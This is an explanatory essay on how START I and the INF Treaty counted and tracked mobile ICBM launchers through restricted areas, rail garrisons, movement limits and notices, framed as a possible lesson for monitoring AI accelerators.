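# Tracking mobile ICBM launchers through restricted areas and movement notices, and what it suggests for AI accelerators

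## Why mobile missiles were hard to count

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based missile with a range above 5,500 kilometers. In the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II), which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces as *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), the United States and the Soviet Union based this threshold on how far apart their mainlands are at the closest, measured from the northeastern edge of the American one to the northwestern edge of the Soviet one. Most Cold War ICBMs stood in silos, which are concrete shafts in the ground. Others were carried by mobile launchers, which are trucks (road-mobile) or railcars (rail-mobile) that can also fire the missiles.

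From 1972 onward, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) signed a series of agreements to cap their long-range nuclear weapons. A cap means little unless each side can count what the other has, and mobile launchers were among the hardest things to count. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991 and in force from 1994 to 2009, dealt with this mainly by restricting where the launchers could be and requiring notice of some of their journeys. New START, in force from 2011 to 5 February 2026, dropped most of the restrictions on location.

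Proposals to limit or monitor the training of powerful AI systems now face a similar problem, because they often depend on knowing how many AI accelerators a country has and where it keeps them. Accelerators are chips, or modules built around a chip, made to train and run AI models. They are far smaller than missile trucks, work in any building with enough power and cooling, and are hidden from satellites by the roof.

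### What a satellite can count

Until the late 1980s, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union let the other's inspectors onto its missile bases. Each relied on national technical means, the treaty term for a state's own remote surveillance, chiefly satellites. Satellites could find silos, which are large and fixed, but not missiles stored in sheds, so the early agreements limited launchers. According to the chronology *Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, the first agreement, in 1972, froze the combined number of launchers on land and in submarines at 1,710 for the United States and 2,347 for the Soviet Union. SALT II, in 1979, limited each side to a combined total of 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers. It also barred both sides from starting to build additional fixed ICBM launchers or moving the ones they had. An analyst who had found a silo could expect to see it at the same coordinates a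 year later.

A missile truck has no fixed location. Suppose a satellite photographs six trucks near one town on Monday and six near another on Thursday. There would be six trucks in total if the first group drove to the second town in between, twelve if it didn't, and an unknown number more if others stood under trees on both days. The photographs establish only a minimum, which is the largest number visible at any one moment, but checking compliance with a treaty ceiling requires a maximum.

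Silos also take months to build, which gives satellites time to notice them, whereas a mobile launcher can drive through a gate in a few minutes. START I's counting rules, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, reflect this difference. A new silo began to count once its builders had finished digging and poured the concrete, or twelve months after they started digging, whichever came first. A new mobile launcher began to count when it first left its factory. *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, the US government's commentary, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, explains that the treaty had special rules on where mobile launchers could be because their mobility makes it hard to verify how many a side has deployed.

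A country could try to lower its missile count by claiming that a launcher was empty. START I prevented this by counting every deployed launcher as containing one missile, even when the missile was visibly outside it. The removed missile was not also counted as a spare, as long as it stayed at the same base. These rules did not help determine how many launchers there were. US officials also concede in their commentary that national technical means, such as satellites, cannot distinguish a launch canister holding a real missile from one holding a training model.

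START I's main ceilings applied only to deployed weapons. A launcher counted as deployed if it contained a missile for operational use, or if the treaty treated it as containing one. Spares, and launchers in storage or repair, were non-deployed. A government could therefore cheat in a second way, by keeping a large stock of spares and bringing it into service in a crisis. To limit this, the negotiators also capped non-deployed weapons, at 250 missiles for mobile launchers and 110 mobile launchers on each side.

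### Why states wanted them anyway

A silo's fixed position makes it easy to count but also easy to hit. Nuclear planners worried about a first strike, a surprise attack meant to destroy a country's weapons before it could use them. A launcher that the attacker cannot find survives such an attack and can fire back, and an enemy who knows this has less reason to attack.

In the 1980s, both governments worried that their ICBMs might not survive an attack. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) describes a growing threat from new American weapons to Soviet ICBMs, the backbone of the Soviet strategic forces. In 1989, President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, sent the president a staff paper on the START talks (*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*). It described both sides' silo missiles as highly vulnerable, and the staff thought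 none of the treaty provisions then under discussion would do much about it. The American remedy was to build mobile missiles too, and the staff expected substantial numbers of the new road-mobile missile to survive even a surprise attack.

The staff wrote in the same paper that making missiles easier to detect also exposes them to attack, so the measures that would help verification most tend to undercut the reason for having mobile missiles, which is to survive an attack. US intelligence estimates of Soviet road-mobile missiles were already very uncertain, and estimates of rail-mobile missiles were even more so.

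How serious this problem was depended on how exact the count had to be, and the staff set out two standards. Under the first, which they called political, the United States would try to detect virtually any cheating, and they thought this might make the dilemma impossible to resolve. The second required only that the United States detect militarily significant cheating in time to respond. Under the second standard, a treaty with deeper cuts needs a more exact count. In the paper's example, 500 hidden weapons would probably change little if each side has 10,000, but could change a great deal if each has 1,000.

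Information that helps someone count mobile missiles does not necessarily help someone attack them, though the staff assumed it did. A count at a base on one day can be made without revealing where a launcher will be a week later, and much of START I's design depends on this distinction.

### First attempts: SALT II and the INF Treaty

SALT II postponed the question of mobile ICBMs. A single sentence in its protocol, published by the Federation of American Scientists as *Protocol to the Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, barred both sides from deploying mobile ICBM launchers or flight-testing missiles for them. The protocol was to expire on 31 December 1981. After that, mobile launchers would count under the treaty's general ceilings like any others, unless the two sides agreed to extend the ban. The treaty did not limit where mobile launchers could go.

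SALT II also singled out one missile, the Soviet SS-16, designed for a mobile launcher. The Soviet Union agreed not to produce, test or deploy it, or to produce its third stage. The ban covered the third stage because the Soviet Union had built the SS-20, a shorter-range mobile missile, from the SS-16's lower two stages. With a stock of third stages, it could have converted SS-20s into something close to SS-16s.

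The treaty never became binding law. President Jimmy Carter withdrew it from Senate consideration after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The United States followed its terms as a matter of policy until May 1986, when President Ronald Reagan abandoned them.

The SS-20 led to the first detailed rules for keeping track of mobile missiles. The State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* describes it as accurate, mobile, easy to conceal and quick to redeploy, with three warheads and a range of 5,000 kilometers, just short of an ICBM's. The INF Treaty of 1987 required both sides to eliminate this class of missile within three years. In the meantime, each government needed to know where the other's missiles were.

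The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987), as published by the Arms Control Association, allowed an SS-20 or its launcher to be only in a declared deployment area, at a declared support facility such as a repair shop or storage depot, or in transit between such places for no more than 25 days. Neither side could add areas or change their boundaries. Within 48 hours after a transit ended, the owner had to report how many missiles or launchers had moved, how they had traveled, when and where they had left and arrived, and their location at least once every four days along the way.

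These rules made it possible to spot a violation in a satellite picture without knowing the national total. A missile truck outside every declared place was a violation unless a transit report later covered it. Without the rules, the other side could not have told from the picture whether the truck was already in the count. Because the reports arrived after a journey was over, the other side could use them to check pictures it had already taken, but not to strike a missile on the road. The drawback was that a missile could travel for 25 days, and two more could pass, before the other side heard of it.

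The INF Treaty made a similar compromise on concealment. In the Federation of American Scientists copy, each side promises not to hide things in ways that impede the other's satellites, but the promise does not cover ordinary camouflage and shelters inside a deployment area. Although the treaty did not otherwise limit ICBMs, it let each side ask six times a year to see a road-mobile ICBM base with the shelter roofs open. This provision lasted until START came into force, or for three years at most.

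The reports went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow joined by a permanent communications link. The two governments had agreed on 15 September 1987 to create them. Notices under START I later went through the same channel.

The INF Treaty had a large weakness as a precedent for START because it required all the missiles it covered to be eliminated within three years. After that, a single SS-20 anywhere was proof of cheating, so the rules on where missiles could be had to work only until then. START would allow hundreds of mobile missiles indefinitely, and inspectors would have to tell the permitted ones from any extras.

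### The American ban and its withdrawal

For most of the START talks, the United States preferred to avoid that task. On 1 November 1985 it proposed to ban mobile ICBMs, citing the difficulty of verification. In the autumn of 1986 it offered to place them under a warhead ceiling if anyone could show how to verify their deployment, but its draft treaty of May 1987 again included the ban.

The United States had reasons besides verification for wanting to ban mobile missiles. Ronald Lehman, the chief American negotiator on strategic weapons, saw the ban as a bargaining chip. His *Memorandum From the Chief Negotiator on Strategic Offensive Arms (Lehman)* advised Reagan that dropping it would give Moscow an unearned concession. He wanted to keep the ban while asking the Soviets how they would meet American concerns about verification and stability. Scowcroft's staff later added that officials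 had doubted domestic politics would allow the United States to deploy its own mobile missiles, in which case it would give up nothing by accepting a ban. The ban is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that mobile missiles could not be counted.

At the Moscow summit in the early summer of 1988, while a ban on mobile ICBMs was still under discussion, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the outline of rules that would permit them. The missiles would stay in restricted areas except when dispersed for operations or exercises, and the owner would give notice once a dispersal began.

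By June 1989 Bush had asked Congress to pay for two mobile ICBMs while his negotiators in Geneva were proposing to ban them. The first was the Peacekeeper, or MX, a ten-warhead missile then in silos. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The ICBM Problem Rolls On* reports the plan to put it on trains that would wait in garrisons at Air Force bases. The second was the Small ICBM, or Midgetman, a single-warhead missile on a truck-like launcher. Scowcroft's staff offered Bush two ways to resolve this contradiction. He could allow both road-mobile and rail-mobile missiles, or only those with one warhead, on the grounds that every undetected ten-warhead missile would add ten warheads to the Soviet force. The single-warhead option would have ruled out both the Peacekeeper trains and their Soviet counterpart.

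In September 1989 Secretary of State James Baker announced that the United States would lift its demand for a ban on mobile ICBMs once Congress funded an American one, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Not Dragging Feet but Is Cautious on New Arms Pact* reported. He repeated the offer to Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze in Wyoming that week, and the Soviet side accepted the American proposals on the elements of verification there. In June 1990 Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on a ceiling for warheads on mobile ICBMs, and they signed the treaty on 31 July 1991.

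START I kept the central idea of the INF rules but made the rules much stricter. Each road-mobile launcher was based in a declared area of at most five square kilometers, and missile trains were based in rail garrisons. A launcher could leave only for listed reasons, and the owner had to give notice of many departures. In return, the treaty preserved the purpose of mobile missiles. An agreed statement, in the Federation of American Scientists copy, allows a side to disperse its launchers in a crisis when it judges that the survival of its forces requires it.

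### The missiles and the 1,100-warhead limit

As of 1 September 1990, the date of the data the two sides exchanged for the treaty, only the Soviet Union had mobile ICBMs in service. It had two types, the SS-25 and the SS-24. The SS-25 carried one warhead and was based on heavy trucks. The SS-24 carried ten and was based either on trains or in silos. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* lists the declared warheads, and dividing by the number per missile gives the number of launchers.

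| Missile | Launcher | Warheads per missile | Warheads, September 1990 | Launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-25 (Soviet) | Truck | 1 | 288 | 288 |
| SS-24 (Soviet) | Railcar | 10 | 330 | 33 |
| SS-24 (Soviet) | Silo | 10 | 560 | 56 |
| Peacekeeper (US) | Silo, with a plan for trains | 10 | 500 | 50 |
| Midgetman (US) | Truck, in development | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Soviet mobile force thus had 321 launchers with 618 warheads, about 6 percent of the 10,271 warheads the Soviet Union declared under the treaty's counting rules. Railcars were a tenth of the launchers but carried more than half of the warheads. Missing one SS-24 railcar threw off an American analyst's warhead count by as much as missing ten SS-25 trucks, and US intelligence found the railcars harder to estimate.

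START I limited each side to 1,100 warheads on deployed mobile ICBMs, within an overall ceiling of 6,000. The treaty attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, whatever an individual missile actually carried, so verifying the limit meant counting launchers of each type and multiplying. A side could fill its allowance with 1,100 SS-25s, 110 rail-mobile SS-24s, or a mixture. The limit forced no reductions. The Soviet Union was 482 warheads below it in 1990, and Russia's total had grown to 720 by July 1998, with 360 on each type. The location rules protected the limit, which a side could otherwise have exceeded by hiding launchers.

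The United States never deployed the mobile ICBMs it was allowed. On 27 September 1991, two months after START I was signed, Bush halted development of the Peacekeeper trains and the road-mobile program. Gorbachev responded in October by stopping the buildup of launchers for rail-based missiles and ordering the trains back to their bases. In January 1992 Bush canceled the Midgetman altogether. When the treaty entered into force in December 1994, the Soviet Union or Russia had built every mobile ICBM under its limits.

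## Restricted areas and deployment areas

START I's location rules, most of which are in Article VI, bound both countries, but in practice only Soviet and later Russian crews had to follow them. For road-mobile launchers, the rules created a small restricted area inside a larger deployment area. Crews kept their launchers in the restricted area and could drive them around the deployment area.

### A small area for counting

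Article VI of the treaty (Federation of American Scientists copy) allowed each side to base its deployed road-mobile launchers only in restricted areas. A restricted area could cover at most five square kilometers and could not overlap another. It could hold no more than ten deployed launchers at once, including visiting ones, and their missiles had to be of a single type. Its shelters together could not have room for more launchers than the owner had declared for that area.

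The shelter rule let analysts set a maximum for the number of launchers indoors, which they couldn't do from photographs alone. A satellite can't see through a roof, but an analyst can count and measure the roofs in a photograph. If the owner declares nine launchers and builds shelters for nine, there is no shelter for a tenth. The rule limiting each area to a single type helped analysts convert the launcher count into a warhead count. In a mixed area, they would have had to identify every truck before multiplying.

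Article VI did not limit how many restricted areas a country could have. Russia's 360 SS-25 launchers of July 1998 could have fit into 36 of them, covering at most 180 square kilometers in total under the treaty's size limit. American analysts could photograph that much ground often and in detail. They also knew where to look, because the two governments exchanged coordinates and site diagrams under a separate agreement. According to the US commentary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement was separate because the Soviet Union wanted to keep this information from the public.

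### A large area for hiding

Each restricted area had to lie within a deployment area, which the U.S. State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions* describes as the area in which launchers carry out their routine movements and exercise dispersals. A deployment area could cover at most 125,000 square kilometers, could not overlap another, and could contain only one base for road-mobile launchers. A base consisted of one or more restricted areas and a maintenance facility. Neither side planned to have more than one base in a deployment area, and according to the U.S. commentary, the limit was the simplest way to avoid arguments about which base a launcher belonged to.

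The maximum size of a deployment area is 125,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of Mississippi and 25,000 times the 5-square-kilometer maximum for a restricted area. If both were circles, the deployment area would be about 400 kilometers across and the restricted area about 2.5 kilometers.

In 1990 the missile division at Teykovo, northeast of Moscow, had 36 SS-25s in four regiments. With one restricted area per regiment, it could have kept all 36 within 20 square kilometers. If the trucks had spread out evenly over a deployment area of the maximum size, there would have been about 3,500 square kilometers for each one. An attacker who couldn't find them would have had to bombard much of the area to be sure of hitting them.

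The small restricted area made it possible to count the launchers while they were inside it, and the large deployment area gave them somewhere to hide when they left. The deployment area's boundary also mattered to the count, because a deployed road-mobile launcher could cross it only for a relocation or an operational dispersal.

### One launcher in the wrong place

Launchers that were not deployed also had a list of permitted places, which included factories, repair and storage facilities, training facilities, test ranges and the maintenance facilities at bases. They could travel between these places. A government could leave a suitable depot off its list, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* points out that the government could not then keep treaty-limited items there.

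Every mobile launcher in the country, deployed or not, had an assigned place. As under the INF Treaty, if a satellite photographed one anywhere else and no permitted journey explained it, the photograph was evidence of a violation, however many launchers the country had. The treaty also confined solid-fuel motors for mobile missiles to listed places, and US officials similarly argue in their commentary that finding a single motor anywhere else would establish a violation.

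Catching at least one hidden launcher is much easier than counting them all. Suppose a country hides *n* launchers, and each has a probability *p* of being in the open under a satellite at some point during a year. If the launchers move independently, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5 percent, that is 64 percent for 20 hidden launchers and 92 percent for 50. The chance of finding all 20, which a full count would require, is effectively zero. The chance of detection also rises with the size of the hidden force, which suits the second standard Scowcroft's staff set out in 1989, detecting militarily significant cheating in time to respond.

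The inference is weakest in assuming that each launcher's chance of being detected is independent of the others'. If twenty launchers are hidden in one warehouse and never come out, a satellite may never see any of them, though their crews then can't practice outdoors with their own trucks. Even when the inference works, it establishes only that a violation has occurred, not whether one launcher is out of place or a hundred are.

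The inference also fails if the owner can always offer an innocent explanation, and several less prominent rules in START I helped rule out such explanations. A government might have dismissed a suspicious truck as a trainer carrying a model missile, so the treaty barred launchers carrying training models from leaving their training facilities. Dummy launchers, a separate class that could not fire anything, had to look different from the real ones in ways satellites could observe. Prototype missiles, which did not yet count as deployed weapons, were barred from the maintenance facilities of missile bases. According to the US commentary, this avoided the suspicion of covert deployment.

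The list of permitted places also had to be short. A government that could declare any number of storage sites could justify having a missile almost anywhere, and foreign inspectors, who had a fixed number of visits each year, could never check them all. START I allowed each side at most 50 storage and repair facilities for ICBMs and submarine missiles combined. This limit was generous, since neither side had more than ten in September 1990.

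### Concealment inside the deployment area

Article IX kept the INF Treaty's compromise on concealment. The article banned hiding things from satellites, but it allowed shelters that protect weapons from the weather, and cover and concealment at ICBM bases and in deployment areas, so crews on patrol could park under trees and pull camouflage nets over their trucks.

This exception severely limits the inference. Inside a deployment area, a launcher far from its restricted area may be on a routine movement, which the owner did not have to report. Suppose a base has 36 declared launchers, and an American analyst sees 30 at home and four in a forest 150 kilometers away. That would not indicate a violation, even if the four turned up somewhere else the next day. To prove an excess from photographs, the analyst would have to see 37 launchers at once, and the crews are entitled to hide them. An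 extra launcher kept permanently in that forest would violate Article VI, but in any one photograph it would look like a launcher on a routine movement.

The problem that the location rules were supposed to solve came back, but only inside the deployment areas. Ten deployment areas of the maximum size would cover 1.25 million square kilometers, about 7 percent of Russia. In the rest of the country, a deployed road-mobile launcher was allowed on the road only during a relocation or an operational dispersal.

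The negotiators could hardly have banned nets and tree cover, because that would have defeated the purpose of mobile missiles. In START I, they instead tried to recover some of the information that this concealment hid at the bases, through inspections and displays with the shelter roofs open.

### The 100-kilometer gap

Article IV also required factories, repair sites and storage sites for a given type of mobile missile to be at least 100 kilometers from any deployment area for that type. The same kinds of sites for launchers had to be at least 100 kilometers from any base that used those launchers. Missile storage sites and launcher storage sites had to be at least 100 kilometers apart, so that a country could not build up a reserve of both in one place.

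According to the US commentary, most of these separations were meant to hinder rapid reload, which means putting a new missile on a launcher soon after the first has left it. START I counted reloading a mobile launcher in under four hours as rapid. Distance alone does not guarantee a four-hour delay, since a transporter averaging 40 kilometers an hour would cover the gap in two and a half hours, leaving an hour and a half for loading. Other limits made large-scale reloading even harder. The maintenance facility at a base could hold only two spare missiles and two spare launchers of each type, in separate storage. Each deployment area could have only two transporter-loaders, the vehicles that carry missiles to road-mobile launchers and load them, for each type of missile based there.

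A country could keep up to 35 missiles at its test ranges, falling to 25 after seven years, and up to 40 non-deployed mobile launchers at its training facilities. Neither stock was much of a threat without the other, so for similar reasons the treaty kept the two kinds of site 100 kilometers apart. Test ranges also had to be 100 kilometers from deployment areas. Without that rule, the commentary notes, the limit of two spares at a base would have meant much less, because a country could have kept a larger supply nearby.

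The rule also helped with counting, because there should have been no factory, depot or repair shop for SS-25 missiles in the 100-kilometer belt around an SS-25 deployment area. An SS-25 missile in a shed there was out of place, even if its owner called the shed one of these facilities.

The Soviet Union had built its facilities long before the rule existed, and three did not comply with it. The treaty exempted two missile storage facilities, at Khrizolitovyy and Surovatikha, and a training facility at Plesetsk near a test range. In exchange, the treaty set a separate limit on launchers at Plesetsk.

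### Rail garrisons

Trains needed different rules from trucks because they can cross the continent on the railroad network. A truck can leave its base in many directions, but the roads and terrain it can use nearby are limited, so a circle on a map describes its patrol area fairly well. A train can leave its base only along the tracks, so START I tightly controlled those exits and set no boundary on where the train could travel afterward.

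| | Trucks | Trains |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Restricted area of at most 5 square km | Rail garrison, with no point on its track more than 20 km from any entrance |
| Number of homes | No limit | 7 |
| Limit inside each home | 10 deployed launchers | 5 parking sites, and no more sites than declared trains |
| Exits | No limit | 2, each with at most 2 tracks |
| Shelters | Room for no more launchers than declared | No more shelters than declared trains, and one train in each |
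| Range of an ordinary trip | One deployment area | No geographical limit |
| Share away on ordinary trips | No limit | At most half of all deployed rail-mobile launchers |

The 20-kilometer limit was measured along the tracks, so a garrison could not get around it by curving a long siding back toward the exit. With seven garrisons, two exits each and two tracks per exit, every missile train in the country had to enter and leave its garrison on one of at most 28 tracks.

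No more than half of the rail-mobile launchers could be on routine trips at once. According to the US commentary, this limit made up for the lack of a boundary on their movement, and trucks had no such limit because they had to stay inside their deployment areas. Trains carrying a given type of missile also had to have the same makeup, with a set number of launchers and supporting railcars, which made them easier to recognize among ordinary freight. They could deviate from this makeup on journeys, when recognizing them would have been hardest.

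The shelter rule for trains was weaker than the one for trucks. A garrison could have only one shelter per declared train and could put only one train in each, but according to the Federation of American Scientists commentary on definitions, a shelter could be big enough for more. An analyst therefore could not establish a firm maximum number of trains by counting shelters. Only an inspector who went inside could confirm that the extra space was empty.

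After the treaty came into force, its members worked out problems of implementation in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission. The U.S. State Department's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995) records two cases from the commission's December 1995 session. In the first, Russia confirmed that inspectors should measure the height of train shelters to the highest point, and the United States prepared to have its inspectors do this at the Kostroma and Bershet' garrisons. The second concerned the boundary of the Bershet' garrison. Several rail spurs just north of its gate connected to the main line but did not appear on the site diagram, so a missile train could have stood there while officially outside the garrison. The United States dropped the matter on the understanding that Russia would not base, store or maintain treaty items on the spurs. Although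 this was only a promise, Russia would have had no excuse for parking a missile train there.

### The SS-25s outside their restricted areas

The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance With Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2005; copy hosted by the Federation of American Scientists) found that Russia had kept some deployed SS-25 launchers outside the declared restricted areas at two bases while those areas were under construction. This was among the concerns that American officials raised with Russia in 2003.

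It is unclear whether this was a violation, because Article VI required Russia to base its launchers in restricted areas but START I did not define "based". In discussing air bases, the US commentary on definitions takes the word to mean long-term operations from a permanent facility, as opposed to temporary stationing. On that reading, Russia might have argued that launchers waiting for their shelters were only stationed temporarily outside the restricted areas, not based there.

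That argument conflicts with another paragraph of the same article, which allowed deployed launchers to leave a restricted area only for routine movements, relocations or dispersals. A routine movement had to be for training, maintenance or testing and end where it began. A relocation normally had to end at a declared facility. Leaving to wait for construction to finish did not fit any of these categories. The United States concluded that Russia had violated both paragraphs and stressed that the launchers had been outside for long periods, which also answers the point about temporary stationing. Russia could presumably have avoided the problem by declaring the temporary quarters as new restricted areas, provided they met the limits.

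In practice, the basing prevented two checks that American inspectors had the right to make, counting the launchers at a declared facility and the warheads on a missile, because these launchers were not at a declared facility. The two governments agreed on a temporary arrangement that let inspectors visit the launchers' locations and let Russia display the launchers to satellites. The arrangement did not make the basing lawful, and the State Department still found a violation. Russia later moved all the launchers away from the two bases and eliminated the restricted areas as treaty facilities, and the United States considered the issue closed.

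Nobody claimed that these misplaced SS-25 launchers were extra, and the same report found Russia in compliance with START I's central limits. The violation was real, but an analyst who had taken it as a sign of a secret force would have been wrong. A launcher out of place is good evidence that someone has broken a location rule, but much weaker evidence that the total is too high.

Russia's foreign ministry rejected the State Department report the day after its date. According to United Press International's *Russia rejects U.S. weapons concerns* (2005), the ministry complained that such documents called Russia a violator without citing facts. Its reply was general and did not address the SS-25s. Five years later Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, said there was no history of cheating on START's central obligations, as the Arms Control Association (2010) reported,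 and that fits the SS-25 case. She also told the Associated Press that neither side had ever accused the other of violating the treaty's provisions, which the 2005 finding contradicts.

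## Routine movements, relocations and transits

START I allowed a deployed missile truck to leave its restricted area only for certain kinds of journey. Exercise and operational dispersals, in which a government could send out many launchers at once, had separate rules. The other journeys were routine movements, relocations and transits. In a routine movement, a deployed launcher left with its missile and came back. A relocation took the launcher and its missile to a new location, where they stayed. A transit was a one-way journey by equipment that was not deployed, such as a spare missile or an empty launcher.

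A single launcher could make all three kinds of movement in its first year. Its drive from the factory to a missile base was a transit, because it carried no missile. It normally began to count as deployed when it reached the base's maintenance facility, and a week of practice in the forest after that was a routine movement. If its commanders later sent it to another base with its missile, that was a relocation. The other government received a report of the transit, two notices of the relocation, and nothing about the routine movement.

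### Where one kind of journey ended and another began

A routine movement, for training, maintenance or testing, had to end at the restricted area or rail garrison where it began. According to the US commentary on definitions in the Federation of American Scientists copy, the only other declared facility the launcher could visit on the trip was the maintenance facility that served its home. If the crew went to stay at any other declared facility, that part of the trip counted as a relocation, even if they had set out only to train.

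This rule mattered even within a single base, because a base could have several restricted areas, each with a declared number of launchers. Without it, a launcher could leave one area for a week's training, which required no notice, and then park in another. The first area would then have one launcher too few and the second one too many, with no record explaining why. Under START I, the move to the second area was a relocation, so the owner had to report it. The same applied when a launcher went directly from its dispersal location to a different restricted area at the end of a dispersal.

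The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty* provides for relocating deployed launchers to test ranges as well as missile bases. A launcher that still counted as deployed could stay at a test range for at most 45 days, and each range could hold no more than three road-mobile and three rail-mobile launchers with that status. Without these limits, a government could have used a test range as an extra base.

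Routine movements had no time limit. A launcher could spend a month in the forest as long as its crew was there for a permitted purpose and eventually brought it back. The owner reported neither the departure nor the return, so the other side could not easily tell whether a launcher was on a long exercise or had in effect left its restricted area permanently.

### Who had to be told, and when

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Center that received a notice had to acknowledge it within an hour. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Notifications* gives the deadlines for notices and their contents.

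| Movement | Notice before | Notice after | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine movement by truck, inside its deployment area | None | None | None |
| Routine movement by train | At least 24 hours before departure | Within 24 hours of return | Garrison, number of launchers, and date of departure or return |
| Relocation | At least 24 hours before departure | Within 48 hours of arrival | Before: number of launchers, origin, destination and departure date. After: also the place and date of arrival and each missile's identifier. For trucks outside the deployment area, a position at least every four days |
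| Transit | None | Within 48 hours of completion | Number and type of items, origin, destination, both dates, means of transport, and the identifier of each missile for mobile launchers |

Only trains needed notices for routine movements, because only they were subject to the rule that at most half of the deployed launchers could be out on such trips at once. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications* explains that the other side needed the departure and return notices to check this limit.

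The notices made it possible to keep a running total of launchers away from their garrisons. If one garrison reported six launchers leaving and another reported nine, the total was fifteen until a return notice lowered it. The total was accurate only to within about a day, because the owner had 24 hours to report a return and had to give only its date. If one train returned in the morning and another left that afternoon, both could appear to be out until the next day.

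Trains carrying test launchers could also leave their test ranges, and a government might have passed off an undeclared missile train as one of them. The treaty therefore allowed only one such train outside the test ranges at a time, with at most three launchers, and each trip had to end within 30 days at the range where it began. No more than six launchers could make these trips in a calendar year. The owner gave notice at least 24 hours before departure and within 24 hours of return. If the train's makeup changed during the trip, the owner also had to describe the extraordinary circumstances that made this necessary.

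START I required no advance notice of transits, and its transit reports, unlike those under the INF Treaty, did not have to include positions along the way. A non-deployed missile could travel for up to 30 days, and its owner had two more days to report the journey. The treaty did not limit how many items could be in transit at once, but items in transit still counted toward the ceilings on non-deployed missiles and launchers.

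### The limits on numbers and time

A relocation had to end within 25 days. At any one time, no more than 15 percent of deployed road-mobile launchers or five launchers, whichever was greater, could be outside their restricted areas for relocation. For rail-mobile launchers, the limit was 20 percent or five.

START I was not yet in force in 1990, but the Soviet numbers from that September show how the limits worked:

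- **Trucks relocating:** 15 percent of 288 is 43.2, so at most 43 could be relocating.
- **Railcars relocating:** 20 percent of 33 is 6.6, so at most six could be relocating. Soviet missile trains had three launchers each, which makes this two trains.
- **Railcars on routine movements:** half of 33 is 16.5, so at most 16 could be out. That is five full trains, with one launcher left over.

The limits grew with the size of the force. Going by warhead figures from the Arms Control Association, Russia had 360 SS-25 trucks and 36 SS-24 railcars by January 2000. It could then have relocated 54 trucks and seven railcars at once, with 18 railcars on routine movements. The alternative limit of five launchers mattered only for countries with 33 trucks or fewer, where 15 percent of the total is less than five. A country with ten trucks could have relocated half of them at once.

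The treaty did not require a government to spread relocations among its bases, because the 15 percent limit applied to the whole country. In 1990, all 36 launchers at Teykovo could have been relocating at once, provided no more than seven from other bases were too. They would have needed destinations with enough room, since each restricted area could hold at most ten launchers.

Even with six launcher railcars relocating and 16 on routine movements, the limits kept at least 11 of the 33 in their garrisons, unless there was a dispersal or some had gone to a test range or another facility. The limits set no such minimum for trucks. While 43 were relocating, the other 245 could all have been on routine movements in their deployment areas without any notice. If an American analyst had found every restricted area empty, that would have been reason to worry about a coming attack, but it alone would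 not have shown a violation of the limits on ordinary movements.

### One launcher between two bases

Suppose Russia plans to move one SS-25 from Base A to Base B by road, leaving at 06:00 on 3 June. The Americans have records of nine launchers in the restricted area at A and eight in the one at B. They also have each missile's unique identifier (a serial number) and the place where the missile is kept.

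**2 June.** Russia must send the first notice by 06:00, stating that one launcher with its missile will leave the restricted area at A on 3 June for the restricted area at B. The Americans do not know which of the nine missiles is leaving, what route it will take or when it will arrive, though the journey must end by 28 June. They have a day to arrange photographs of A before and after the departure.

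If Russia changes its plans, it must send a correction at least 12 hours before the scheduled date. If the new date is more than four days from the old one, it must also send a new notice at least 24 hours before the new departure. Without this rule, a government could have announced a relocation and kept postponing it, and always had an explanation for a truck on the road.

**3 to 14 June.** The truck leaves on time, crosses out of A's deployment area on 4 June, enters B's on 13 June and reaches the restricted area there at 18:00 on 14 June. The Americans receive no messages about it during this time, but they can use the first notice to interpret their photographs. The notice accounts for one SS-25 on a road between the two bases, but not for two in the same photograph. They should also find one fewer launcher at A. If a photograph taken on 8 June shows nine launchers there, and no other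 notice explains the ninth, Russia has one more launcher than it has accounted for.

By 18:00 on 16 June, Russia must send the second notice. It gives the missile's identifier, the dates of departure and arrival, and the truck's position at least once every four days while it was outside the deployment areas, with the date and time of each position. Suppose these positions are for 4, 8 and 12 June. The Americans now know which missile moved and roughly how it traveled, and they can compare the positions with photographs they already have. They update their records to eight launchers at A and nine at B, and the national total stays the same.

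In this case the Americans learn the route 13 days after the launcher left. If Russia had used all 25 days for the journey and all 48 hours for the report, the Americans would have learned it after 27 days.

### Why the positions came late

As under the INF Treaty, analysts could use positions reported after the journey to check old photographs, but an attacker could not use them to hit a truck on the road. The negotiators probably kept the delay for this reason. The first notice revealed that a launcher would be between two known places, but the owner did not have to disclose the route in advance.

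The two governments also kept movement notices from the public. Under an annex they later added to the protocol, neither could publish the other's notices of relocations or train movements until three months after the journey ended, and the government that sent a notice could extend the ban indefinitely. Each could publish the other's transit reports after three months, and the sender could not extend that ban. Geographic coordinates in any notice had to stay secret permanently.

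### Using notices to read photographs

According to the US commentary in the Federation of American Scientists copy, the notices were meant to help each side prepare for inspections and understand activities that its satellites detected. A notice could explain a puzzling satellite image or make an ordinary-looking one suspicious, as with the image of nine launchers still at Base A on 8 June.

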